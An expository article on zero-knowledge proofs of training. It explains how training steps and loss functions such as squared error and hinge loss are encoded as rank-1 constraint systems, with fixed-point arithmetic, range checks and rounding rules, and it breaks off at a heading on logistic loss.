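# Encoding machine-learning loss functions as rank-1 constraint systems to verify training

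## Proofs of training and rank-1 constraints

A proof of training is a cryptographic proof that a machine-learning model results from a stated training algorithm run on a particular dataset. The party that trained the model produces the proof, and others can check it without seeing the dataset or the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Proof systems work on equations over a finite field rather than on ordinary programs, so proving a training run requires first rewriting it as such equations, including the loss function that measures the model's errors. A common form is the rank-1 constraint system (R1CS), a list of equations that each set the product of two weighted sums equal to a third.

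Proofs of training are needed when one party makes a claim about training and another has reason to doubt it. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023), which formalised the notion, gives the example of a company that sells credit decisions made by a model and is accused of skipping the measures meant to keep those decisions fair. A regulator could in principle ask for the data and repeat the run, but the data may hold customers' financial records, the weights are a trade secret, and the run may need hardware the regulator lacks. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for large language models, where developers withhold data and weights and outsiders can rely only on a model card (the developer's own description) or a programming interface.

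### Training as arithmetic

Training repeats a short cycle. At step $t$ the model has weights $\theta_t$ and makes a prediction $\hat y_i = f(\theta_t, x_i)$ for each example $x_i$ in a batch of $B$ examples. The loss compares the predictions with the correct answers $y_i$:

$$L(\theta_t) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} \ell(\hat y_i, y_i).$$

The gradient $g_t = \nabla L(\theta_t)$ gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the update moves the weights a little way against it,

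$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, define the goal of training as the weights that minimise the total loss over the dataset. The cycle is a procedure for approaching that goal, and it may well stop short of it.

For logistic regression, a simple model that predicts yes or no, Garg and colleagues write the whole cycle in one line:

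$$\theta_{j} = \theta_{j-1} - \frac{a}{B}\, X_j^{\top}\bigl(f(X_j\theta_{j-1}) - y_j\bigr).$$

Here $X_j$ is the $j$-th batch as a matrix, $a$ is the learning rate and $f$ maps each score to a probability. The formula uses the gradient of the loss but not its value, so a proof of the training run has to encode the derivative of the loss. The loss itself needs encoding only if the proof must also show its value.

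### What a proof has to guarantee

The developer is the *prover* and the regulator is the *verifier*. The prover first publishes *commitments*, short strings computed from the dataset and from the weights. The prover cannot later substitute different data without changing the string, and nobody can work out the data from the string. A cryptographic hash of the dataset together with a long random number has both properties. The prover keeps the dataset, the weights and all the intermediate numbers of the run. These form the *witness*, the private values that make the public claim true.

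Completeness means that an honest prover with a valid witness always convinces the verifier. *Soundness* means that if no witness exists, a dishonest prover can get a proof accepted only with negligible probability. Soundness is not quite enough for training, because commitments are short strings and there are far more datasets than short strings. For almost any pair of commitments, some dataset and model that fit the claim very likely exist, even if nobody could ever find them. The verifier wants to know that the prover has them. Groth's *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* defines this stronger property, knowledge soundness, using an algorithm called an extractor. Given full access to the prover's internal state, the extractor can compute a witness whenever the prover produces an acceptable proof. *ZKBoost* (2026), on proofs of training for the decision-tree method XGBoost,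 also requires knowledge soundness, so a successful prover must know both a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it.

*Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Its definition also uses an imagined algorithm, a simulator that has no access to the witness but produces proofs that nobody can tell apart from real ones. If such a simulator exists, real proofs cannot leak the witness.

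Finally, the verifier has little computing power, so the proof has to be *succinct*, meaning that its length and the time to check it must grow much more slowly than the computation. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of more than forty proof systems, require this growth to be polylogarithmic, or no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the computation's size. A SNARK, or succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge, combines succinctness with knowledge soundness and needs only one message from prover to verifier. "Argument" means that soundness holds only against provers with bounded computing power, though most writers, including cryptographers, still say "proof".

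### The constraint system

Fix a large prime $p$ and let $\mathbb{F}$ be the integers from $0$ to $p-1$ with arithmetic modulo $p$. In the definition that Setty, in *Spartan*, uses, an R1CS instance consists of three square matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ over $\mathbb{F}$ and a vector $io$ of public inputs and outputs. The instance is satisfiable if there is a witness $w$ such that

$$(Az)\circ(Bz) = Cz, \qquad z = (io,\, 1,\, w),$$

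where $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Written out, row $i$ is the equation

$$\Bigl(\sum_j A_{ij}z_j\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_j B_{ij}z_j\Bigr) = \sum_j C_{ij}z_j .$$

Each row is one *constraint*. The fixed entry $1$ in $z$ lets constraints include constants. The constraints are called rank-1 because the left-hand side of each, multiplied out, is a quadratic expression in $z$ whose coefficient matrix is a column times a row, and so has rank one. The matrices are public and encode the computation, while $w$ contains all the private numbers.

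The usual measure of a computation's size is its number of constraints, which doesn't count every operation. Additions and multiplications by constants add no constraints, because they can be included in the weighted sums inside an existing one. For example, computing $(z_1 + z_2)\cdot z_3$ doesn't require a separate variable for $z_1 + z_2$, because the row of $A$ can encode the sum directly. A product of two variables requires one constraint, since each constraint can contain only one such multiplication.

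For machine learning the difference is large. Take a linear model with $d$ features, whose prediction is $s = \theta_1x_1 + \dots + \theta_dx_d$. If the weights are public constants, $s$ is a weighted sum and costs nothing. If weights and features are both variables, it costs $d$ constraints: one for each product $q_k = \theta_kx_k$ up to $k = d-1$, and a last one,

$$\theta_d\, x_d = s - q_1 - \dots - q_{d-1},$$

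which delivers the sum along with the final product. During training the weights change at every step and the data are private, so the expensive case is the normal one.

*A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) lists Plonkish arithmetization, algebraic intermediate representations and customizable constraint systems among the alternatives to R1CS that have become more popular. Additions count towards the size of a Plonk-style circuit, unlike in R1CS, so Plonk gate counts and R1CS constraint counts are not directly comparable.

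### A worked example, with a division

Angel, Blumberg and colleagues, in *Efficient Representation of Numerical Optimization Problems for SNARKs*, translate a small C program by hand. The program takes an integer $a$, cubes it in a loop, adds 3 and divides 30 by the result. A compiler unrolls the loop, gives every new value of a variable its own name and drops the steps that involve only constants. Three equations remain:

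$$s = a\cdot a, \qquad c = s\cdot a, \qquad r = \frac{30}{c+3}.$$

The first two are already constraints, but the third is not, because R1CS has no division. One remedy is to use Fermat's little theorem, which gives $x^{p-2}$ as the inverse of any nonzero $x$ modulo $p$. Computing that power takes a number of multiplications proportional to $\log p$, so a single division needs several hundred constraints for a 256-bit prime.

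There is a much cheaper way. The prover works out $r$ by any means at all, puts it into $z$, and the constraints only check that

$$r\cdot(c+3) = 30.$$

*Advice* is a value that the prover computes outside the circuit and the constraints only check. Angel and colleagues state the general condition that a checker $V$ may replace a computation $F$ if $V(x,y)=1$ exactly when $F(x)=y$. The encoding of training uses advice throughout, because division, square roots and rounding are much easier to check than to carry out with additions and multiplications.

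With $z = (a, r, 1, s, c)$, each constraint supplies one row of each matrix:

| Constraint | Row of $A$ | Row of $B$ | Row of $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a\cdot a = s$ | $(1,0,0,0,0)$ | $(1,0,0,0,0)$ | $(0,0,0,1,0)$ |
| $s\cdot a = c$ | $(0,0,0,1,0)$ | $(1,0,0,0,0)$ | $(0,0,0,0,1)$ |
| $r\cdot(c+3) = 30$ | $(0,1,0,0,0)$ | $(0,0,3,0,1)$ | $(0,0,30,0,0)$ |

Adding two rows of zeros to each matrix would make it square, as the definition requires, and would introduce only the equation $0\cdot 0=0$. The 3 is the coefficient of the constant entry in the last row of $B$, so adding it doesn't take a separate row.

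For $a=3$ the intermediate values are $s=9$ and $c=27$, so $c+3=30$ and $r=1$. The vector is $z=(3,1,1,9,27)$, with public part $(3,1)$ and witness $(9,27)$. Multiplying out gives

$$Az=(3,9,1),\qquad Bz=(3,3,30),\qquad Cz=(9,27,30),$$

and indeed $3\cdot3=9$, $9\cdot3=27$ and $1\cdot30=30$. A prover who claimed $r=2$ for the same input would fail on the last row, where $2\cdot30$ is not $30$.

Advice is safe only if the check allows at most one value. If $c+3$ were zero, no $r$ would satisfy $r\cdot0=30$, so the prover could not produce a proof, which is the right outcome for a division by zero. If the numerator were a variable and both it and $c+3$ were zero, every $r$ would pass and the prover could choose any value.

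Division in the field also differs from division in C. For $a=2$ the C program computes $30/11$ and returns 2, the quotient rounded down. In a small field with $p=101$, the constraint $r\cdot11=30$ rejects $r=2$ and accepts $r=67$, because $11\cdot67=737=7\cdot101+30$. Angel and colleagues leave this mismatch aside to keep the example simple, but an encoding of training has to handle it because nearly every number in a training run is a fraction.

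### From constraints to a short proof

With a SNARK, the prover doesn't have to send $z$, which would reveal the witness and require the verifier to redo every multiplication. Two systems for R1CS show the main trade-off.

Groth16, the system from Groth's paper, first turns the list of constraints into a single statement about polynomials. It assigns a distinct point to each of the $n$ constraints and defines $U(X)$, $V(X)$ and $W(X)$ as the polynomials whose values at the $q$-th point are the $q$-th entries of $Az$, $Bz$ and $Cz$. All $n$ constraints hold exactly when $U(X)V(X)-W(X)$ is zero at all $n$ points, which means it is divisible by $t(X)$, the polynomial that vanishes at those points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a test at one secret random point almost certainly exposes a false claim. The prover carries out this test on elements of an elliptic-curve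 group, which look like encrypted values. The proof consists of three such elements, whatever the size of the computation.

Groth's scheme requires a setup in which someone chooses the secret point and a few other secret numbers, publishes group elements derived from them, and then destroys the secrets. Anyone who keeps a copy of the secrets can forge proofs, because Groth's simulator, the algorithm that establishes zero knowledge, uses them to make valid proofs without a witness. The published elements also depend on the matrices, so a developer who changes the network's architecture or the number of training steps in the circuit needs a new setup.

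Setty's Spartan has no secrets to destroy. It rests on sumcheck, an interactive protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point, and a hash function stands in for the verifier's random choices so that the proof is again a single message. The verifier reads the matrices once, in public, and keeps a short commitment to them for later use. Setty compared the two systems on one core of a laptop, at $2^{20}$ constraints, or about a million:

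| | Groth16 | Spartan |
|---|---|---|
| One-time preparation | 71.9 s, with secrets | 15.1 s, public |
| Proving | 76.2 s | 36.3 s |
| Proof size | 128 bytes | 142 KB |
| Verification | about 2 ms | about 100 ms |

Either proof takes little computation to check, but a million constraints is very few for training. Garg and colleagues experimented on a dataset of 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. A single pass of predictions over such a dataset takes $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, multiplications of a private weight by a private feature.

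### The claim that a proof of training establishes

Garg and colleagues start from a public learning algorithm that takes a dataset and some randomness and returns a model:

$$\mathsf{model} = \mathsf{Train}(\mathsf{data}, \mathsf{rand}).$$

The randomness covers choices such as how the records fall into batches. A proof of training then consists of three algorithms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sigma &= \mathsf{Commit}(\mathsf{data},\mathsf{rand}),\\
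(\mathsf{model},\sigma',\pi) &= \mathsf{Prove}(\mathsf{data},\mathsf{rand}),\\
b &= \mathsf{Verify}(\sigma,\sigma',\pi).
\end{aligned}
$$

The verifier receives a commitment $\sigma$ to the data and randomness, a commitment $\sigma'$ to the model, and the proof $\pi$, and outputs $b=1$ to accept or $b=0$ to reject. It also knows the training specification, including the architecture, number of steps, learning rate and batch size. Soundness means that, once $\sigma$ is fixed, no efficient prover can make the verifier accept any model other than the one $\mathsf{Train}$ returns on the committed data and randomness. A prover who chooses the randomness might search for a value that suits it, and Garg and colleagues note that the verifier can generate the randomness instead.

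In the R1CS, the two commitments are in the public part of $z$, and the specification determines the matrices. The witness contains the dataset, the randomness, the weights after every step and all intermediate values. One group of constraints checks that the public commitments match those computed from the witness. The rest check the training run from the initial weights to the final ones.

This definition is looser than that of a SNARK in that the verifier may spend time proportional to the running time $T$ of the training, though the proof must still be shorter than $T$. It deliberately accepts larger proofs in exchange for faster proving, but such a proof would not help a regulator who has only a laptop. The definition also assumes that the trainer committed to the data honestly. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, distinguish computational integrity,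 the assurance that an output came from running the stated program on the given input, from data integrity, which concerns where the input came from. A proof of training provides computational integrity, but data integrity requires something more, such as a signature on the data from a source the verifier trusts.

A *proof of inference* shows less than a proof of training. It shows that a certain model gave a certain answer, but not how the model was trained. In Peng and colleagues' formulation, the public values are a query $x$ and an answer $\hat y$, the witness is the weights $\theta$, and the relation is $f_\theta(x)-\hat y=0$. The commitment $\sigma'$ links the two kinds of proof, so a customer of the credit company could check that a decision came from the committed model and that this model came from the declared training. Garg and colleagues also distinguish their notion from the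 earlier "proof of learning", which is meant to show that somebody did the computing work of training and does not aim to keep the data private.

Proving the whole training run takes a lot of computation because every step adds a prediction, a gradient and an update to the constraints. The trainer can instead prove a property of the finished model. In zkLLMPoT, by Liang and colleagues, the auditor chooses test sequences $S$ after the trainer has committed to the weights, and the trainer then proves the value $v = L(f_\theta(S))$ of an agreed loss on them. The work this takes does not depend on the number of training steps, but the proof does not connect the weights with any dataset or algorithm. Other properties do involve the training data. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), the prover certifies a claim about the model relative to a committed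 training set, and the verifier does not have to trust that the prover followed any prescribed steps. Otti, a compiler by Angel and colleagues, checks that a solution is optimal however the prover found it.

Whether a proof should cover the training run or only the resulting model depends on what the developer has promised. Garg and colleagues object to proofs that cover only a model's accuracy, partly because training in practice often stops short of the best solution and partly because some promises concern the training procedure itself. Differential privacy is the clearest example. It limits what a model can reveal about any single record, usually by adding noise to the gradients during training. Runs with and without the noise can end at the same loss, so a regulator cannot tell from a proof of the loss whether noise was added. A buyer who only wants the model to do well on fresh test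 data doesn't need a proof of the training run.

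## Representing real numbers in a finite field

Developers train neural networks on graphics processors (GPUs) in floating-point arithmetic. A floating-point number has a sign, a significand (an integer with a fixed number of bits) and an exponent that sets the position of the binary point. The format covers very large and very small values with about the same relative precision. After each operation, the processor rounds the result to the nearest number the format can hold.

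A finite field has no counterpart to this rounding. Division gives another whole number instead of a fraction, as $30/11$ did modulo 101. Counting up from $p-1$ also leads back to 0, so no element is really larger than another, and without an order there is no nearest number to round to.

Each floating-point addition rounds, so a sum depends on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^8+1)-10^8$ is 0 and $(10^8-10^8)+1$ is 1. On a GPU, that order can vary from run to run. *Sable* (2026), which describes a proof system for the outputs of language models, points out that results change with the GPU routine, the batch shape and the order of summation, so floating-point inference is not strictly a function of its inputs. A proof needs a statement with one right answer, so most proof systems for machine learning replace floating-point numbers with scaled integers, whose sums are exact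 in any order.

### Fixed-point encoding

A fixed-point number is a real number stored as an integer multiple of a fixed fraction $2^{-m}$. The encoding multiplies by $2^m$, rounds, and reduces modulo $p$:

$$\mathrm{enc}(x) = \mathrm{round}(2^m x) \bmod p.$$

A negative integer $-k$ becomes $p-k$. Decoding leaves elements below $p/2$ unchanged and subtracts $p$ from the rest. *Bionetta* (2025), which describes a framework for turning neural networks into R1CS, instead puts the boundary at $2^{b-1}$ for a $b$-bit prime. This shrinks the negative range, but the top bit alone shows the sign.

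*Bionetta* gives a small example with $p=9967$ and five fractional bits. The number 0.2 becomes 6, and $-0.3$ becomes $-10$, or 9957. Their product modulo $p$ is 9907, which stands for $-60$. Each factor was scaled by 32, so the product is scaled by 1,024 and represents $-60/1024\approx-0.059$, close to the true $-0.06$.

A sum keeps the scale of its terms and adds no constraints, but a product has as many fractional bits as its factors combined. In a deep network, the integers soon become too large for the field. *Bionetta* reports that in keras2circom, an earlier compiler, the scale factor of each weight cannot exceed $10^{76/\ell}$ in a network of $\ell$ layers. With 30 layers this limit is about 340, or a little over eight fractional bits, and training runs are much deeper than that. *Rescaling* limits this growth by dividing a product by the scale, with rounding, to restore the original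 precision.

### Rescaling one product

Take $m=8$, so that the scale is 256. The numbers 1.3 and 0.7 become 333 and 179, and their product is 59,607. Dividing by 256 gives

$$59{,}607 = 256\cdot 232 + 215,$$

and the quotient 232 stands for $232/256=0.90625$, where the exact answer is 0.91. The field cannot carry out this division with remainder, so the prover supplies the quotient $q$ and the remainder $r$ as advice, and a single constraint relates them to the factors $a$ and $b$:

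$$a\cdot b = 256\,q + r.$$

This constraint alone doesn't determine the quotient, because a prover can choose any quotient and solve for $r$. For example, to make the quotient 1,000, which stands for about 3.9, the prover sets $r = 59{,}607-256{,}000 = -196{,}393$, written in the field as $p-196{,}393$. The constraint therefore needs a *range check*, a set of further constraints that force $r$ to be an integer from 0 to 255.

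The quotient needs a range check too, which is easier to overlook. Suppose $p=2^{31}-1$ and the constraints check only the remainder. The prover lowers $r$ by one, to 214, and makes up the difference by adding the inverse of 256 to $q$. In this field the inverse is $2^{23}$, since $2^8\cdot2^{23}=2^{31}$, which is 1. The new quotient is 8,388,840, and

$$256\cdot 8{,}388{,}840 + 214 = 2^{31} + 59{,}606,$$

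which is 59,607 modulo $p$. The prover has just shown that 1.3 times 0.7 is about 32,769. If $r$ has $m$ bits and $q$ has $k$ bits with $2^{m+k}\le p$, this can't happen, because the possible values of $2^m q + r$ are then all different and all below $p$. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) describes the general danger in the same terms: without bounds, wrapped-around values satisfy the same equations and let in models that the specification excludes.

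When a quotient $q$ may be negative, the constraints check $q+2^{k-1}$ instead of $q$. *NanoZK* (2026), which covers layer-by-layer proofs for language models, uses this kind of offset.

### What range checks cost

The simplest range check works bit by bit. To show that 215 has at most eight bits, the prover supplies the bits 11010111, and for each bit $b_i$ a constraint

$$b_i\,(1-b_i)=0$$

leaves only the values 0 and 1. The sum $\sum_i 2^i b_i$ is a weighted sum, so it can take the place of $r$ in the constraint for the product without a constraint of its own. The same goes for $q$. The cost is one constraint per bit.

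With 16 fractional bits, the remainder has 16 bits. If the quotient can have up to 32 bits, a rescaled product takes $1+16+32=49$ constraints, one for the multiplication and 48 for rounding.

It therefore matters how often a computation rescales. An inner product, the basic operation of a neural network, adds up many products, and the constraints can rescale each of them or wait for the sum. A sum of 1,000 products may be 1,000 times as large as one, so its quotient needs ten more bits:

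| Inner product of 1,000 terms | Multiplications | Bits to check | Constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale every product | 1,000 | 48,000 | 49,000 |
| Rescale the sum once | 1,000 | 58 | about 1,060 |

Rescaling once is also more accurate, because it rounds once instead of 1,000 times. *FairZK* (2025), which covers proofs that a model treats groups fairly, also postpones rescaling until after several multiplications when the field is large enough. *Bionetta* uses 80 fractional bits in a 254-bit field. Computing $x^5$ without rescaling midway would need 400 bits, which is more than the field can hold. The circuit therefore computes $x^3$ first, with 240 fractional bits, and rescales it to 80. It then multiplies by $x^2$, which brings the total back to 240, and rescales again.

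Compilers differ in how they organise the checks. According to *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks*, the ezkl framework breaks values into digits in base 16,384 and checks them all with one shared range check, while zkml adds new checks wherever an operation needs them. Some of these checks are redundant because others already imply them, but removing a necessary one makes the attacks above possible again. Lookup arguments, which prove that values appear in a fixed public table, check many bits at once, so each check takes less computation.

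The proof could also omit range checks. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) describes a system that publishes every quotient and remainder, so the verifier can check the ranges directly. The public data for the part of a model it covers total 2.08 MB, and the verifier's work grows in proportion to the amount of data. In a proof of training, the quotients and remainders would include intermediate results computed from private data, so publishing them would reveal much of what the proof is meant to hide.

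### Keeping sums below the modulus

Range checks make the quotient and remainder unique for a given field element, but they don't ensure that this element is the true sum. If the products add up to more than $p$, the sum wraps around and the constraints rescale the wrong integer.

Let the factors be integers with $|a_i|\le A$ and $|b_i|\le B$. Then an inner product of $n$ terms cannot wrap around if

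$$n\,A\,B < \frac{p}{2}.$$

If the range checks also keep $2^m q+r$ between $-p/2$ and $p/2$, both sides of the constraint lie in an interval that contains exactly one integer for each field element. The two sides are then equal as integers whenever they are equal modulo $p$.

For the 1,000-term example, with products below $2^{48}$, the sum stays below $2^{58}$, far from the limit in a 254-bit field. But large fields are slow. Garg and colleagues report that training their logistic regression took about 1 second in ordinary 64-bit floating point and 11.5 seconds in a 128-bit field, not counting any work on a proof. Small primes suit ordinary processors much better but leave much less room for large sums. *Sable* uses a prime near $2^{31}$, where a sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit integers can reach $2^{29}$, within a factor of two of $p/2$.

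The condition assumes that $A$ and $B$ bound the factors, but a dishonest prover could choose factors that exceed them. The bounds therefore have to hold from the start of the computation. *FairZK* checks the range of the prover's committed data and model parameters. The range check on each quotient then supplies the bound for the next operation.

If a gradient exceeds its range at some training step, no valid witness exists and the honest prover cannot finish the proof. The training specification must either set a range wide enough for the largest value that may occur or require values to be clipped at the limit, which takes a comparison and more constraints.

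### Rounding error over many steps

In the worked example the quotient 232 is the exact value rounded down, although 233 is closer. Rounding to the nearest multiple costs nothing extra. The constraint adds half the scale before dividing, and

$$59{,}607+128 = 256\cdot 233+87$$

gives 233, which stands for 0.9102.

Over a training run, the choice of rounding rule matters more than the size of one error. Rounding down never errs upward, even for negative numbers. For example, $-59{,}607 = 256\cdot(-233)+41$ becomes $-233$. Each rescaling lowers the value by about half a unit on average, so a weight drifts by about 500 units over 1,000 updates. With eight fractional bits, that is nearly 2, which would ruin most models. Errors from rounding to the nearest multiple can be positive or negative. If they are roughly independent, 1,000 of them typically add up to about nine units, or 0.04. The system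 in *Agree on the Model* rounds to nearest and rounds exact halves away from zero, so that $x$ and $-x$ always round to opposite values.

Rounding to nearest can stop training, though it causes little trouble in inference. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a gradient of 0.1, the update is 0.001. This is less than half of $1/256$, the spacing between values with 8 fractional bits, so it rounds to zero. If the gradient stays at that size, the weight never changes. More fractional bits help, but a gradient of $10^{-6}$ with a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ needs about 29 of them to have any effect.

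*Probabilistic truncation* is another remedy. It rounds up with a probability equal to the remainder divided by the scale, so 59,607 becomes 233 with probability $215/256$, or 84 percent, and 232 otherwise. The result is correct on average, and very small updates take effect in a small fraction of the steps. Garg and colleagues use random masks to rescale. Their prover simulates a computation among several parties, each of which holds only a share of every number. To remove the last $m$ bits of a number $a$, the parties reveal $a+r$ for a random mask $r$ and work with the low bits of that sum. In the usual form of this technique, the carry out of the low bits determines whether the result rounds up or down, and a uniformly random mask gives each outcome the required probability.

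The R1CS encoding of random rounding with the fewest constraints would let the remainder range from $-255$ to 255, so that both neighbours pass. But the prover could then choose the direction at every rescaling instead of leaving it to chance, and could push thousands of small choices the same way. An exact rounding rule removes this freedom. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead proposes a scheme that openly allows such slack. It adds up an error budget for fixed-point arithmetic and accepts each coordinate within a stated tolerance of the required value. If a tolerance of $2^{-16}$ applied to each weight after each step, a prover could move a weight by 0.15 over 10,000 steps, even without counting how later steps amplify earlier changes.

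Designers also vary the number of bits with the kind of value. *NanoZK* describes the following formats for language-model inference:

| Value | Range | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Activations after normalisation | $-1$ to 1 | $3\times10^{-5}$ |
| Scores before they become probabilities | $-8$ to 8 | $5\times10^{-4}$ |
| Sums of squares used in normalisation | 0 to 64 | $2\times10^{-3}$ |

Each value takes about 16 bits, and converting between formats requires a range check. Training is harder to fit into this scheme because gradients vary over many orders of magnitude, often within one run.

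How much precision a long computation needs is not easy to say in advance. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, give a worst-case bound. If every operation adds an error of at most $e$ and no intermediate value exceeds $B$, the error after a chain of $d$ additions and multiplications is at most

$$e\,(2B+3)^d,$$

as long as this stays below one. For $B=1$ and a chain of 100 operations the factor is $5^{100}$, so the bound calls for about 232 fractional bits on top of those wanted in the answer. In practice errors partly cancel, and far fewer bits often do. *ZKBoost* reports that its fixed-point version of XGBoost matches the accuracy of the floating-point version to within 1 percent, although it also replaces two functions in the training procedure with approximations. That is encouraging for decision trees, but it says little about a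 deep network trained for thousands of steps, where each step starts from the rounded weights of the last.

### Emulating floating point exactly

Proving floating-point operations directly would take many constraints. For a multiplication, the constraints would have to multiply the significands, shift the result into standard form, round it by IEEE 754 rules, adjust the exponent and handle special cases such as infinity. Addition is harder still, because the two significands must first be aligned by a shift that depends on the data. Additions need no constraints of their own in fixed point but would need many in floating point, so R1CS would lose its main advantage for inner products.

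Angel and colleagues estimate that assigning the product of two 64-bit floating-point numbers can take hundreds of constraints. *Evaluate and Guard the Wisdom of Crowds* (2023), on proofs for combining crowd workers' answers, cites an earlier circuit that uses about 8,000 gates to check one multiplication bit by bit. Gates and R1CS constraints are different units, but both figures are well above the 49 constraints needed for a rescaled fixed-point product.

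The same paper proposes a check that needs fewer constraints. It represents a number as $s\cdot2^{e-e_0}$, where $s$ is the significand, $e$ is the exponent and $e_0$ is a fixed offset. The prover supplies the result of a multiplication as advice, and the constraints check that the exponents add up, apart from a small correction, and that the relative error is at most $2^{-(w-1)}$ for a $w$-bit significand. For 32-bit numbers, with $w=23$, this bound is $2^{-22}$. The method keeps the wide range of floating point, which would suit gradients. But it doesn't check for the exact IEEE result, so the prover may again have some choice in the last digit.

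Even exact emulation wouldn't reproduce a GPU run unless the constraints also added the terms in the order the GPU happened to use.

### Proofs that tolerate rounding error

A fixed-point proof establishes the result of a particular rounded computation. How far this result lies from the exact one is a separate matter, which one can settle for instance with interval arithmetic, by carrying a lower and an upper bound through the calculation. Das and colleagues build the tolerance into the proof itself. They consider a circuit $C$ of additions and multiplications over the complex numbers, an input $x$ and a claimed output $y$, and let both prover and verifier compute with rounding. For any tolerance $\Delta$ and error probability $\varepsilon$ there is a smaller tolerance $\Delta_0$ such that

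- an honest prover always succeeds if $|y-C(x)|\le\Delta_0$;
- every prover fails, except with probability at most $\varepsilon$, if $|y-C(x)|>\Delta$.

Between the two thresholds the theorem promises nothing.

The underlying protocol, by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, starts from a claim about the output. It uses sumcheck to reduce this, layer by layer, to a claim about the input, which the verifier can check alone. Over a finite field, a random test point almost always exposes a false claim, for the same reason as in Groth16. With rounding, each test must accept small deviations from zero, and a nonzero polynomial can be small at many points. A prover could therefore shrink a large error a little in every round until it falls within the tolerance.

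Das and colleagues limit how fast the error can shrink. They take all test points from the $N$-th roots of unity, which are evenly spaced on the unit circle in the complex plane. If a nonzero polynomial $f$ of degree at most $D$ has maximum size $M$ on that circle, then for a random test point $r$

$$\Pr\bigl[\,|f(r)|\le\alpha M\,\bigr]\le D\left(\alpha^{1/D}+\frac1N\right).$$

For $D=2$ and large $N$, the chance that $f$ falls below a hundred-millionth of its maximum is about 1 in 5,000. The verifier then sets the thresholds by working backwards from the input, so that with high probability an output error above $\Delta$ will still be too large to pass the last check.

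Each round may lose a factor of $\alpha$ in precision, so the number of bits between $\Delta$ and $\Delta_0$ grows in proportion to the circuit's depth, up to a logarithmic factor. For 100 layers of $2^{14}$ gates and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the formula in the proof gives about 200,000 bits. That number is sufficient, though far fewer may be enough. By comparison, 32-bit floating point has 24 bits of precision, and a training run is much deeper than 100 layers. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a verifier would accept a prover with an ordinary GPU result.

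The construction also needs public bounds on the size of every intermediate value. It covers only additions and multiplications, so comparisons and divisions would first need polynomial approximations. In the zero-knowledge version, communication grows almost in proportion to the length of the witness, and the witness in a proof of training includes the whole dataset.

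## Writing loss functions as constraints

Training uses a loss function through its derivative. For a linear model with score $s=w\cdot x$, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_w\,\ell = \frac{d\ell}{ds}\,x,$$

so the loss contributes a single factor to the weight update, $d\ell/ds$, called the *error signal*. A network with several outputs has one error signal per output, and backpropagation carries them back through the layers. Every loss therefore has two costs in constraints, one for its value and one for its error signal, and a proof of the training run usually incurs only the second.

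The constraint counts below assume 32-bit numbers with 16 fractional bits, a 254-bit field, and range checks that use one constraint per bit. Computing the score takes about one constraint per feature, plus a rescaling. Computing the loss requires additional constraints.

### Squared error

For predicting a number $y$, the usual loss is $\ell=(s-y)^2$. The difference $s-y$ is a weighted sum and costs nothing, so one constraint gives the value:

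$$(s-y)\cdot(s-y)=\ell.$$

With eight fractional bits, a score of 1.3 and a target of 0.7 become 333 and 179. The difference is 154 and its square is 23,716, which represents $23{,}716/65{,}536\approx0.362$, close to the exact answer of 0.36. The square has twice as many fractional bits as its factors, but it needs no rescaling unless it is multiplied again. A batch of $B$ examples needs $B$ constraints, because adding the losses requires no further constraints and the verifier can divide the total by $B$.

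The error signal is $2(s-y)$, again a weighted sum, and adds no constraints at all.

### Hinge loss

Support vector machines sort examples into two classes, with labels $y=1$ and $y=-1$, by minimising the hinge loss

$$\ell=\max(0,\;1-y\,s).$$

The loss is zero once the score is on the correct side by a margin of at least 1. Tan, Gascón and colleagues use this loss and logistic regression as their two main examples in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*. A finite field has no ordering compatible with its arithmetic, so computing the maximum in the loss requires a sign test.

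Let $t=1-y\,s$. The prover supplies two numbers $u$ and $v$ as advice, and the constraints check that

$$y\cdot s = 1-u+v,\qquad u\cdot v=0,\qquad 0\le u,v<2^{32}.$$

The first equation sets $t=u-v$, and the second requires $u$ or $v$ to be zero. If $t$ is positive, $u$ must equal $t$, and if $t$ is negative, $u$ must be zero, so $u$ is the loss. This takes 66 constraints, two for the products and 64 for the bits.

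Both range checks are necessary. Suppose $t=0.5$, which is encoded as 128 with eight fractional bits. The correct values are $u=128$ and $v=0$. Without the range check on $v$, a prover could instead use $u=0$ and $v=p-128$, which also satisfy both equations and make the loss zero.

The error signal is $-y$ when $t$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so training requires the sign of $t$, not $u$. Another encoding gives the sign directly by adding $2^{32}$ to $t$ and writing the result as 33 bits. The top bit $b$ is 1 exactly when $t\ge0$, so the loss is $b\cdot t$ and the error signal is $-y\cdot b$. Computing either one takes 35 constraints, including the one for $y\cdot s$. The hinge loss has no derivative at $t=0$, but this encoding sets $b=1$ there, which removes a choice the prover might otherwise have.

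*Bionetta* uses the same test for the ReLU function $\max(0,x)$, the most common nonlinear step in neural networks. It decomposes the whole field element, so a ReLU takes 255 constraints in a 254-bit field, far more than a test on a number with a known range. Rescaling then needs no further constraints, because dropping the lowest bits already in the witness divides the number by a power of two and rounds down. The hinge loss can also use one set of bits for both the sign test and rescaling, if the constraints test the sign of $t$ before rescaling the score.

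### Logistic loss

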